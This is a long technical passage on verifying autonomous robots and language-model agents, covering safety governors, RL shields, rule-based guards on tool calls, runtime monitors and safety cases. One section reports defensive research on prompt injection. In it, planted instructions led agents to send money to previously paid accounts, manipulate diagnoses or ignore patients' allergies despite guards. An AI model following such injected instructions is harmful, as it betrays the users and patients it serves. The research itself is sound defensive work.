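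Dividing the software into more parts does not solve this. Zheng and colleagues, who recommend a Simplex layer around large AI models in vehicles and robots, warn that perception errors carry over into the symbolic description of the world that the checks rely on. A perception component that can report "unknown" would help with a dirty lens, but not if the network is confidently wrong. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *GURU* that when a learned model's own confidence is used as the check, it has the same blind spots on unfamiliar inputs as the model.

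The governor therefore needs a reading that does not depend on the network, such as the laser scanner's. It can still make use of the camera by taking the smaller of the two distances:

$$\text{clearance} = \min(\text{scanner distance},\ \text{camera distance})$$

With this rule, a mistake by the network can make the robot stop unnecessarily, but can never make it continue when the scanner has detected an obstacle. The scanner can still miss obstacles, because its beam can pass through a glass door or under an overhanging pipe. Dust or steam could also affect both sensors at once, so the second sensor adds less protection than it seems to.

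### Shields for controllers that learn

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. A real robot that learned this way would try dangerous actions too, so it would need protection during training as well as afterwards.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how to compute a governor for this purpose, which they call a shield. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, together with a rough model of which states can follow each action. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks the worst response that the model permits. It calculates the set $W$ of all states from which the controller can avoid breaking the requirement forever. In operation, the shield permits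 only actions that are certain to keep the system in $W$:

$$\text{allowed}(s) = \{\,a : \text{every state that can follow } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } W\,\}$$

A shield can give the unverified controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the controller's choice and replace an unsafe action with a safe one.

A water tank example, adapted from the research with simpler numbers, shows why the calculation has to look ahead. The tank must always hold at least 1 litre. Whenever the controller opens or closes the valve that fills the tank, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three steps. While the valve is closed, the tank can lose up to 1 litre per step. If the controller closes the valve at 3 litres, the level could fall to 2, then 1, then 0 before the valve may open again. The shield must therefore forbid closing the valve at 3 litres, although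 the level is still well above the limit. Closing it at 4 litres is safe, as long as opening the valve again stops the fall.

The set $W$ has the same purpose as $R$ in the Simplex design, but $R$ depends on one particular fallback controller. $W$ includes every state from which at least one strategy would work, so a shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in the model.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In one, a neural network learned to drive a car around a block. With a shield, the car never crashed and learned faster, whereas without one it was still crashing into walls at the end of training. The shield took 2 seconds to compute and required only data on which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. That distance left ample room to turn away, since the car could turn 90 degrees while moving about 23 pixels forward.

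In another setting, a network learned to play the video game *Seaquest* from images of the screen. The shield made sure that the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out and did not surface without a reason. The network scored as well as before and never broke either rule. But the shield got the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's internal state, not from the images. A real robot has no such source of correct values, so its shield would have the same difficulty as the governor with the false clearance reading.

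The researchers say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because nobody can tell which actions are unsafe without some idea of what they lead to. The model can be rough, but it must include everything that could happen. If the tank springs a leak that the model omits and loses 2 litres per step, the shield will still permit closing the valve at 4 litres, which will empty the tank in two steps. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work on shields for black-box environments and unknown dynamics. A shield that learns its model from data needs evidence that the learned model is right, which brings back part of the original problem of verifying a learned component.

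### Rules for the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts by sending requests, known as tool calls, to other programs, for example to issue a refund, delete a file or move a robot's arm. Nobody can verify the model, but each call has a name and a short list of values, such as an amount and an account number, so a governor can check the calls with symbolic rules, however large the model is.

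Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each one has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One rule for a household robot is:

Before the robot pours a liquid, the system should check whether the target is on the list of things that may get wet, and stop if it is not.

Instead of stopping execution, a rule can require the user's permission, trigger a fixed action, or make the language model reconsider. The last option is the weakest because it relies on the component that caused the problem.

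The researchers tested hand-written rules on tasks that would lead a household robot to cause fires, electric shocks and other damage. The robot carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds, whereas the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds per task. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result shows that rules can stop known dangers but is much weaker evidence that they can stop unforeseen ones.

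Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household robot, they report a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. By the usual definition of recall, the rules missed about 29 percent of unsafe cases, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement elsewhere that the rules stopped 95.56 percent of them. One rule did not flag putting a kettle full of wine on the stove as unsafe. Another banned all pouring, which would also prevent the robot from watering houseplants. For a simulated driverless car, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. One of o1's rules made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within 5 metres.

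Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied the faults in machine-written rules more closely. A language model turned the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into rules. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could get past it. A simple program, using only the rules and the tool descriptions, found that 37 percent of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13 percent of the 53 for the shop could not work as written, and it repaired or rejected them.

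With the remaining rules in place, the share of the agent's changes to the airline's records that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. For the shop, the share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their rules in the proof language Lean. Their guard admits a call only under the following condition:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{admit} \iff\ &\text{some permission covers the call}\\ \land\ &\text{every requirement holds}\\ \land\ &\text{no prohibition applies}\\ \land\ &\text{every check ran without an error}\end{aligned}$$

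Because of the last line, missing information leads to a refusal instead of an accidental approval. The program that makes the decision has been proved to match the logical meaning of the rules, including rules about what happened earlier in the conversation. In tests with simulated customers, unguarded agents made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid, while guarded agents made none.

The proof requires that every call that matters pass through the guard and that the facts the guard receives be true. Similarly, the robot's governor requires that no command reach the motors without passing through it and that its clearance reading be accurate. To meet the second condition, the guard takes its facts from the company's database, so an attacker's planted note saying that the customer has already agreed to a payment does not count as evidence. Consent is harder to record reliably. In the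 experiments, another language model simulated the screen on which customers confirm a change, and some of its records of consent were wrong.

*GURU* describes a system that automates engineering simulations and uses a rules engine to check each consequential action against hard limits. Switching off the symbolic constraints lowered a quality score for the simulation grids from 98 to 85 percent on 312 aircraft surfaces. The score measures how well the grids capture the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's skin. Removing either of two learned components lowered the score more, by 23 and 18 points. Grosvenor and colleagues took these results from their 2025 paper, which used an earlier grid generator. The experiment shows that the rules improved the grids, but it did not measure how many harmful actions they prevented.

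### What the rules cost

Rules also stop actions that would have been fine. The table compares the two effects in several tests. The banking and customer-service tests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, often hidden in text it reads.

| Test | Harmful tasks or attacks that succeed: no rules | With rules | Legitimate tasks completed: no rules | With rules |
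|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot (Wang and colleagues) | 0–79%, depending on hazard | 0% | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Banking agent (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Agents in seven fields, with permission only to read (Sankar and colleagues) | 57.9% | 5.9% | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| The telecoms part of the same test | 55.1% | 2.4% | about 75% | about 75% |

The most striking drawback is the fall from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The agents in that test had no permission to change any records, so they could not complete tasks that required a change. This restriction also partly explains why they resisted the attacks. The telecoms tasks rarely required changes, and there the guard blocked nearly all the attacks without this drawback. How much a rule interferes with legitimate work depends on how often that work resembles what the rule forbids.

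In the banking test, a rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. The rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. The banking figures for legitimate work come from just 16 tasks, so the true effect on legitimate work could be noticeably larger or smaller.

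General rules seem to produce more false alarms than rules for a specific job. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70 percent of attacks but also fired on 29.3 percent of harmless runs. *Sapien* (2026) instead generates a new policy for each task. Across four models, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with these policies and 45 without. When a policy did prevent an agent from finishing, it was usually because the program that generated the policy had no access to the agent's environment and included wrong assumptions about the data or the steps involved.

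Asking a person to decide can reduce false refusals, but it takes that person's time. In the tests of AgentSpec on agents that write and run code, the rules flagged 333 programs, and reviewers judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. These tasks were designed to be risky, so the share of false alarms would probably be much higher in ordinary work, and people who see mostly false alarms may start to approve everything.

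Refusals hinder an agent less when they include the reason. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". With the rule and hint, agents repeated fewer forbidden calls (719 blocked calls instead of 983) and more often met the missing requirement and retried successfully.

In some settings, rules even help the agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Yu et al., 2026) explains that a forbidden change can corrupt records that the rest of the task depends on, leaving the agent unable to succeed. The paper reports that its four hand-written checks raised the success rate of the small model GPT-4o mini on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 percent.

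### Harms that no rule names

A guard that enforces its rules perfectly still permits any harmful action those rules allow. In 8 of 288 attacks on the banking agent, the attacker's instructions led the agent to send money to someone the user had paid before. The rules allowed these payments because the written policy does, although the user had not asked for them.

Other harms occur in the agent's written reply rather than in a tool call. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks of this kind still succeeded in 30.2 percent of guarded customer-service and travel conversations, compared with 41.0 percent of unguarded ones. For some kinds of attack on medical agents, such as manipulating a diagnosis or getting the agent to ignore a patient's allergies, between 21 and 37 percent of attempts succeeded despite the guard. A rule could inspect the text of a reply, but nobody can write a general test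 for a wrong diagnosis, just as nobody can write one for whether an image contains a person.

The governor on the inspection robot's motors has the same limitation. The network can misread a pressure gauge even when every motion command is safe, so the reading needs a separate check.

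## Checking assumptions while the system runs

The proof of the robot's governor assumes that the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. The satellite proofs assume that following a route leads the agent to believe it has arrived. Engineers choose these assumptions at design time, and some may be false in a real plant or in orbit. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap" and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems.

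A runtime monitor can report when an assumption fails. From that moment the proof no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

### From a sentence to a state machine

Suppose engineers verified the inspection robot's agent on the assumption that after a move command, the robot reports arrival within 5 seconds. (Each command covers only a short stretch of corridor.) In temporal logic, this is

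$$\Box\,(\text{move} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 5}\,\text{arrived})$$

where $\Diamond_{\le 5}$ means "at some point in the next 5 seconds".

Tools can translate many such formulas into state machines. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors as Moore machines, which have a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them and an output for each state. The arrival monitor needs three states and a timer:

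- Idle: a move command starts the timer and leads to Waiting.
- Waiting: an arrival report leads back to Idle, but if more than 5 seconds pass first, the machine goes to Violated.
- Violated: the machine stays here whatever happens next.

In the Waiting state, the machine ignores further move commands because the oldest command has the earliest deadline and, under this formula, one arrival report satisfies all the commands. An engineer who wants a separate report for each command needs a different formula.

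Here is the monitor running on a short log, with a clock signal every tenth of a second:

| Time (s) | Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Move command | Waiting | Undecided |
| 3.8 | Arrival report | Idle | Undecided |
| 9.0 | Move command | Waiting | Undecided |
| 12.0 | Battery reading | Waiting | Undecided |
| 14.1 | Clock signal | Violated | False |
| 16.5 | Arrival report | Violated | False |

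The robot eventually arrives, but the assumption has already failed. Without the clock, the monitor could not have detected the failure until the late report came in at 16.5 seconds, and it would never have detected the failure if the wheels had jammed and the robot had sent no more messages.

### What a monitor can decide

The verdict is "undecided" for most of this log because a monitor sees only the beginning of a run. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse a three-valued logic that Bauer and colleagues designed for this situation. Given a log $t$ and a property $\varphi$, the verdict is

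$$\begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } t \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if no infinite continuation of } t \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A verdict of true or false is therefore final. The next table shows which verdicts are possible for four properties of the robot.

| Property | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
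|---|---|---|
| The robot never hits anything | No | Yes, at the first collision |
| The robot eventually reaches the charger | Yes, on arrival | No |
| Every move command eventually leads to an arrival report | No | No |
| Every move command leads to an arrival report within 5 seconds | No | Yes, when a deadline passes |

A monitor for the third property would be useless, because no observation could show that the property holds or fails. A robot that has been stuck for a long time might still arrive, and it might fail on the next command even if it has always arrived before. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. Adding a deadline solves the problem, but somebody has to choose its length. If 5 seconds is too short for a crowded corridor, the monitor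 will report violations when the robot is working normally.

A monitor can only partly check some properties. Amjad and colleagues give a new, computer-checked proof of a classic theorem that every property of this kind combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the warning light stays on until the robot arrives" means that the light never goes off before the robot arrives (safety) and that the robot eventually arrives (liveness). A monitor can detect a violation of the safety part but not of the liveness part.

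A monitor is also limited by what it can observe. Bollig shows that if a system produces the same observations with and without a fault, no monitor can detect the fault. A distance sensor stuck at 6 metres gives the same readings as a working one as long as the nearest wall is 6 metres away. In other cases the fault eventually becomes visible, but there is no limit on how long that takes. Similarly, the arrival monitor depends on the robot's own reports, so if the robot misjudges its position and reports arrival too early, the monitor will accept the report.

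### Predicting a violation

A monitor that has a model of the system can sometimes reach a verdict earlier. In one of Bollig's examples, the system will produce exactly one of two signals, one harmless and one an error. Once the monitor observes the harmless signal, it can confirm that no error will ever occur, which it could never do without the model.

Luckcuck describes two uses for such predictive monitoring. If the model shows that a property will remain satisfied for some time, the monitor can pause to save computing power. If the model shows that a violation is possible, the system may be able to prevent it.

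Suppose the robot in the log above is still 4 metres from its destination at 12.0 seconds. Its top speed is 1.5 metres per second, so it can travel at most 3 metres before the deadline at 14.0 seconds. A predictive monitor could therefore raise the alarm 2 seconds before the deadline.

This prediction takes one multiplication and requires a reliable distance reading. With a more complicated model, the monitor may have to search through many possible futures, as a model checker does, while the robot is moving. The model also adds another assumption about the world. If the robot can go faster than 1.5 metres per second down a ramp, some alarms will be false.

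### The same assumptions for the proof and the monitor

If engineers write the assumptions separately for the model checker and the monitor, the two versions might not match. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, warn that separating assurance during development from assurance during operation leads to fragmented arguments that cannot adapt to changes.

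Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, generate both the environment model used in model checking and the runtime monitor from one file, so that both use the same assumptions. The file lists an agent's beliefs and actions, with constraints on how they can occur. A constraint can specify that one belief requires or excludes another, that one must come before another, or that an action causes a belief. The model checker AJPF explores only the inputs that the constraints allow, and the monitor checks the real inputs against the same constraints.

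In a test on a cruise-control agent, one constraint was that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and another was that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. These constraints reduced the search from 7,378 states to 2,947, and the time from about 12 minutes to four and a half.

The researchers then changed the agent so that it no longer overrode the driver. They wanted to prove that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually either believe this again or brake. This is false if the driver keeps accelerating in a dangerous situation, but the constraint excludes that case, so the property holds in the constrained model. In a motorway simulation, they caused a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor reported the violation at the moment of acceleration but could not stop the car. Designers should be especially suspicious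 of an assumption like this one, because it excludes the situation where braking matters most.

For a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, AJPF ran out of memory without assumptions, but with nine assumptions it completed a proof, checking 10,438 states in 51 seconds. One assumption was that a command to open the rover's mast always leads to the belief that the mast is open. In a test with a deliberate mast failure, the monitor detected the violation only when the rover issued its next command, which was to turn.

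The monitor took an average of 0.68 milliseconds to process each event for the rover and about 0.5 for the car. Neither the time per event nor memory use grew with the length of the log. This overhead is low, but the times do not include the wait for an event that reveals the fault. If the rover had done nothing until the mast opened, this monitor would have reported nothing. Adding a deadline and a clock, as in the arrival example, would fix that.

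### Grasping a piece of space debris

Simulations can hide a reality gap, as Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) found in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*. They studied a robotic arm meant to grip a spent rocket stage by its nozzle and pull it closer. The software was almost finished when they began to verify it.

The researchers wrote 20 requirements and used different methods for different ones. They used the program verifier Dafny to prove properties of a model of the software that chooses where to grip. They built monitors for eight requirements, including those on the gripping force and the pulling distance. Three others had neither a proof nor a monitor, including the requirement that the target be motionless before the arm touches it. In the simulation and the laboratory, the researchers did not set the target moving.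 They acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to check that the target is still, since real debris may tumble.

The monitors read log files after each run, so they could not have intervened. One advantage of using finished runs is that the log contains an event marking the end. If a required event has not happened by then, the monitor can change its verdict from undecided to false.

To test the monitors, the researchers reduced the gripping force to 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the gripper during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations. This shows that the monitors work for one fault, but the researchers chose that fault, and it directly affected a quantity that a monitor was measuring. The test provides little evidence of how many other faults the monitors would catch.

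Comparing simulation with hardware was more informative. Farrell and colleagues required a force of 180 newtons and a pull of 0.3 to 0.5 metres. The simulated arm met both requirements, but the real one violated them even when no fault was deliberately introduced. The gripper could not always reach its maximum force of 180 newtons, and a safety mode kept the arm from pulling as far as planned. The researchers relaxed the requirements to 100–180 newtons and 0.2–0.5 metres.

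Relaxing a requirement after a violation can be reasonable, but it can also remove a real fault from the records. In this case the new force range came from experiments. After such a change, the designer should also repeat any proof that relied on the old range.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

The monitors described so far check events and numbers that engineers can name. The network that recognises people relies on a vaguer assumption, that the camera images will resemble those in its training data. Engineers can't write this in temporal logic, so they use a statistical monitor, often called an out-of-distribution detector. It scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

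The simplest score uses the network's confidence. If the network gives "person" 51 percent and "pillar" 49 percent, the monitor treats the image as doubtful. The monitor gives no warning when the network assigns high confidence to a wrong label.

Another kind of score looks at the outputs of the network's hidden units, usually in one of the last layers. Engineers record these numbers for the training images and measure how far a new image is from them, taking into account how much each number normally varies:

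$$\text{score}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $i$, $\mu_i$ is its average over the training images and $\sigma_i$ is its typical variation. Suppose two units have averages of 4 and 1 and typical variations of 1 and 0.2. An image with outputs of 6 and 1 scores 2. An image with outputs of 5 and 2 scores about 5.1, although its outputs are closer to the averages, because the second unit's output rarely varies that much. With a threshold of 3, only the second image would trigger an alarm.

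This score also depends on what the network has learned. If the network does not respond to a person in a grey coat against a grey wall, its hidden units may produce almost the same numbers as for an empty corridor. The monitor then treats the image as familiar and misses the network's failure.

### Misses and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also produces more false alarms. Evaluations often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 percent of familiar images, then report how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. This makes methods easy to compare, but a 5 percent false-alarm rate would be unusable on the robot. At 30 images a second, the monitor would average 1.5 false alarms every second. To limit false alarms to one per eight-hour shift, it could wrongly flag only about one image in 860,000, and a threshold that high would probably miss many more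 unfamiliar images.

Requiring three alarms in a row removes fewer false alarms than it seems to, because successive images are nearly identical. A harmless reflection that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next two. If errors were independent, a 5 percent rate would produce three in a row only about once every four or five minutes.

Most alarms will also be false if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the monitor flags 90 percent of unfamiliar encounters and 5 percent of familiar ones. In 1,000 encounters, it will raise on average about 50 false alarms and 0.9 genuine ones, so fewer than 2 percent of alarms will be genuine. These rates are illustrative, but the generic monitoring rules for language-model agents in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* had a lower detection rate and a higher false-alarm rate.

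### Why the guarantees differ

When the arrival monitor returns "false", the log violates the formula, provided that the log is accurate and the monitor's program is correct. Engineers can prove the program correct for every possible log.

No such result exists for the image monitor. Engineers estimate its false-alarm rate from a sample of familiar images, and the rate may change with the season or the lighting. Its miss rate is even less certain because the estimate depends on which unfamiliar images they choose to test. A monitor that catches 95 percent of images with smoke or a dirty lens may catch far fewer of those with a person in a reflective suit.

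Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not catch every error, because the network can make mistakes on ordinary images, as TaxiNet did. It could also flag images that the network recognises correctly, such as a person in an unusual costume.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of monitor, for example with the rule "if the score stays above 3 for half a second, the robot must stop within 2 seconds". A logical monitor can check this rule exactly, but engineers still need statistical evidence that the score will be high when the network is wrong.

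### After an alarm

If the alarm occurs during testing, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) recommend in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* that developers revise the assumption, repeat the model checking and test again. If the alarm occurs after deployment, the system should hand control to a person or a failsafe, or reason about whether it is still safe. Luckcuck describes an autonomous vehicle that enters a safe stop mode if, for example, another vehicle comes closer than the design-time model allows.

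A person can take over only if someone is available and has time to understand the situation. After a late arrival, the inspection robot might try once more and then call an operator. If there is evidence that the brakes are weaker than the governor assumes, the robot should stop at once and stay there until somebody has checked them. If the image monitor raises an alarm, the robot could slow down and rely on its laser scanner, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

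The designer could also pass the alarm to the BDI agent as a belief and write plans for it. This would double the agent's input combinations from 16 to 32, still few enough to model check. Those plans need a proof that does not rely on the assumption that just failed. The original proof may not hold after the robot restarts, because the robot may be in a state that the proof doesn't cover, such as halfway between two rooms with no route.

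Frequent false alarms can make monitoring ineffective, which is why the designers of ACAS X assigned a penalty to every alert. Plant staff who restart a robot several times an hour for no reason may stop checking before they restart it, or ask someone to switch the monitor off. Engineers should record how often each alarm is genuine and how people respond, and reserve full stops for alarms that justify them. They should also log whether each monitor is switched on, since a disabled monitor provides no evidence that its assumption still holds.

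## Combining the evidence into an argument for the whole system

The inspection robot's engineers now have a proof about its agent, failure rates for the network that recognises people, brake tests and monitor logs. None of these establishes whether the whole robot is safe. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes the same problem with a simulated Mars rover. The rover's developers used a different technique for each part, including the model checker AJPF and the program verifier Dafny, and left linking the results to future work.

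### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states that a component guarantees one property provided that its inputs satisfy another. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, wrote contracts for a rover that must reach a target on a grid map without hitting anything:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees | Evidence |
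|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Valid camera input and a known grid size | It lists an obstacle wherever one exists; the rover's own square is on the grid and clear | Testing and simulation (planned) |
| Planner | Every listed obstacle is real and on the map | Every plan is a chain of adjacent squares that avoids the obstacles | Proof in Event-B, a formal modelling method |
| Agent | Every plan avoids the obstacles | It chooses the shortest plan | Formal verification of the agent program |

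Write $A$ for a component's assumption and $G$ for its guarantee. If the first component's output is the second one's input, the contracts combine as follows:

$$\left.\begin{aligned} &A_1 \Rightarrow \Diamond G_1 \\ &G_1 \Rightarrow A_2 \\ &A_2 \Rightarrow \Diamond G_2 \end{aligned}\right\}\ \text{so}\ \ A_1 \Rightarrow \Diamond G_2$$

The middle line links the two components, and engineers have to check it separately. They can then apply the rule twice to join all three components and conclude that, given valid camera input, the agent will eventually return the shortest path to the target.

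The rule applies however engineers established each contract, so it can combine contracts supported by proofs with contracts supported by tests. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest evidence it depends on. The conclusion also has no deadline, because $\Diamond$ means only "eventually". For a robot that must stop for people, engineers would need to put a time limit in each guarantee and add up the limits.

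The wording of each assumption matters too. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, the planner's assumption rules out imaginary obstacles but not missing ones. If the detection component overlooks a rock, the assumption still holds because every listed obstacle is real, but a plan that avoids them all can hit the rock. Only the detection component's contract rules out this case, and it is the only contract in the chain without a proof.

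### A rover with four kinds of evidence

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, developed the method further on a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear waste store. They divided its software into four components and chose a technique for each:

- Localisation estimates the rover's position. The researchers read the code and confirmed that it reports only one position at a time. Simulation would have told them little, because the simulated sensors had no noise.
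- Navigation drives the rover to a given point. They ran 47 simulations with random destinations.
- The agent decides where to go and when to inspect. They checked it with AJPF.
- The radiation sensor's software labels each reading green (below 120), orange (120 to 250) or red. They modelled it as a program of a few lines and proved it correct by hand.

The contracts guided this work, but no formal link connects a contract to its evidence, so someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. In the navigation tests, the rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its destination on average. The researchers had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres in each direction and concluded that the component met its contract. However, the worst run ended 43 centimetres away, and that tolerance allows at most about 35 centimetres in a straight line. (The paper also gives a standard deviation of 4 millimetres,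 which is impossible for 47 runs that include results of 8 and 43 centimetres. Four centimetres would fit.) An error of 43 centimetres may be harmless for a radiation reading, but the contract should state that it is acceptable.

The agent's evidence had a different gap. One guarantee was that the rover inspects any uninspected point it reaches. In the agent program, the action "inspect" doesn't name a point, so a rover that skipped point 4 could satisfy the translated property by inspecting point 5. The researchers therefore verified a second version, which refers to the agent's beliefs about what it has inspected.

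They also built a tool that turns each contract's guarantees into runtime monitors, which slowed the rover negligibly. The tool doesn't yet generate monitors for assumptions. Most assumptions about other components don't need monitors, because another component's guarantee covers those assumptions, but assumptions about the building do.

### From contracts to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the smaller claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom.

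Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, built one for the rover with the infrared sensor and 28 formalised requirements. They identified 25 hazards, such as running out of battery, and derived three requirements for the whole rover. The results for these were very different:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| The rover never runs out of battery | Proved from the components' contracts in under 20 seconds |
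| The rover visits every hot spot it can reach | Proved for grids of 3 by 3 (in minutes) and 4 by 4 (in hours); larger grids did not finish |
| The rover never hits an obstacle | Not proved for the whole rover |

The third proof failed partly because the researchers had no model of the vision system. They did prove in Event-B that, on a grid of any size, the planner never produces a route through a known obstacle. The safety case can use that result, but the claim about collisions also needs evidence about the vision system.

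Even the successful battery proof didn't settle its branch of the argument. The researchers listed four claims that an assessor would have to accept:

1. The formula means the same as the English requirement.
2. The verification tool, and the programs that translate models for it, are trustworthy.
3. The different models of the rover describe the same design.
4. The result is valid, given what it assumes about the other components.

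The proof mainly supports the fourth claim. For the first and third, the researchers relied partly on people comparing documents by hand. They describe much of the work of combining the results as ad hoc and say it required close cooperation between the verification and safety experts.

Work on the safety case also changed the rover's design. After the hazard analysis, the team added a component to check the map. They made the software output the remaining charge so that they could prove the battery requirement from the components' contracts. Engineers who start the safety case after the design is complete have less chance to make such changes.

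A safety case can also go out of date. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a tool that converts results from the model checker PRISM into part of the argument diagram and regenerates that part when the model or the results change. This keeps the diagram consistent with the latest results, but people still have to decide whether the new argument is convincing.

### When proof, simulation and trials disagree

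Contracts join evidence about different components. Engineers can also apply several techniques to the same task and use each to correct the others. Webster and colleagues call this corroborative verification in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. Their example is a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors confirm that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand in the right place and is pulling. The researchers wanted to know whether at least 95 percent of handovers succeed or, by a lower standard for research, at least 60 percent.

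At first, the model checker PRISM calculated a success rate of almost 100 percent, but only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. In the other 20 the robot dropped the leg, a possibility the formal model had left out. The researchers then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, and it dropped the leg three times. The formal model had therefore underestimated how often the robot drops the leg, and the simulation had overestimated it.

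Next, ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The pressure sensor missed a gentle pull seven times, the tracking system lost the leg three times, and the robot dropped it twice.

When the researchers put the measured sensor error rates into the formal model, its answer was still almost 100 percent. The model let each sensor keep taking readings until all of them were satisfactory or 100 seconds had passed, so one bad reading hardly mattered. But the measured rates described a whole handover, not a single reading. After the researchers allowed each sensor only one result per handover, the calculated rate fell to 90.0 percent. Adding dropped legs and a rare software crash brought it to 88.0 percent:

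$$(1-0.071)(1-0.031)(1-0.02)(1-0.002) \approx 0.88$$

The simulation, after similar corrections, gave 87.8 percent. The researchers had adjusted both the simulation and the formal model to match the trials, so this close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A hundred trials narrow the true rate only to roughly 80 to 94 percent, but that is enough to conclude that the robot meets the 60 percent standard but not the 95 percent one.

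The earlier disagreements were more useful because they revealed an omitted failure and a misused error rate. The simulation also revealed the software crash, which happened once in 500 runs, when the program that plans the arm's movements failed to respond. If the real robot crashes at that rate, the chance of seeing a crash in 100 trials is less than one in five.

### The inspection robot in numbers

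Suppose engineers have proved that the inspection robot's agent stops whenever it believes a person is present, and that it believes this whenever the camera network or the laser scanner reports one. The robot can then fail to stop for a person if both detectors miss them, if the agent decides wrongly, or if the brakes fail:

$$P(\text{fails to stop}) \le P(\text{both miss}) + P(\text{wrong decision}) + P(\text{brakes fail})$$

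This sum is an upper limit whether or not the failures are related. The proof makes the second term zero if its assumptions hold. If tests show that the brakes fail in no more than 1 encounter in 100,000, most of the remaining risk probably comes from perception.

Let each detector miss 1 person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person in

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

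of encounters, or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as steam from a leaking pipe. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The joint rate is then

$$0.1 \times 0.001 + (0.9 \times 0.001)^2 \approx 0.0001$$

or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. For a robot that meets 50 people a day, the difference is large:

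| Detectors | Chance of missing a person | Expected misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 18 |
| Two, with independent misses | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 |
| Two, with a tenth of misses shared | About 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 |

Not every miss leads to an injury, because people can step aside, but the robot should not depend on that.

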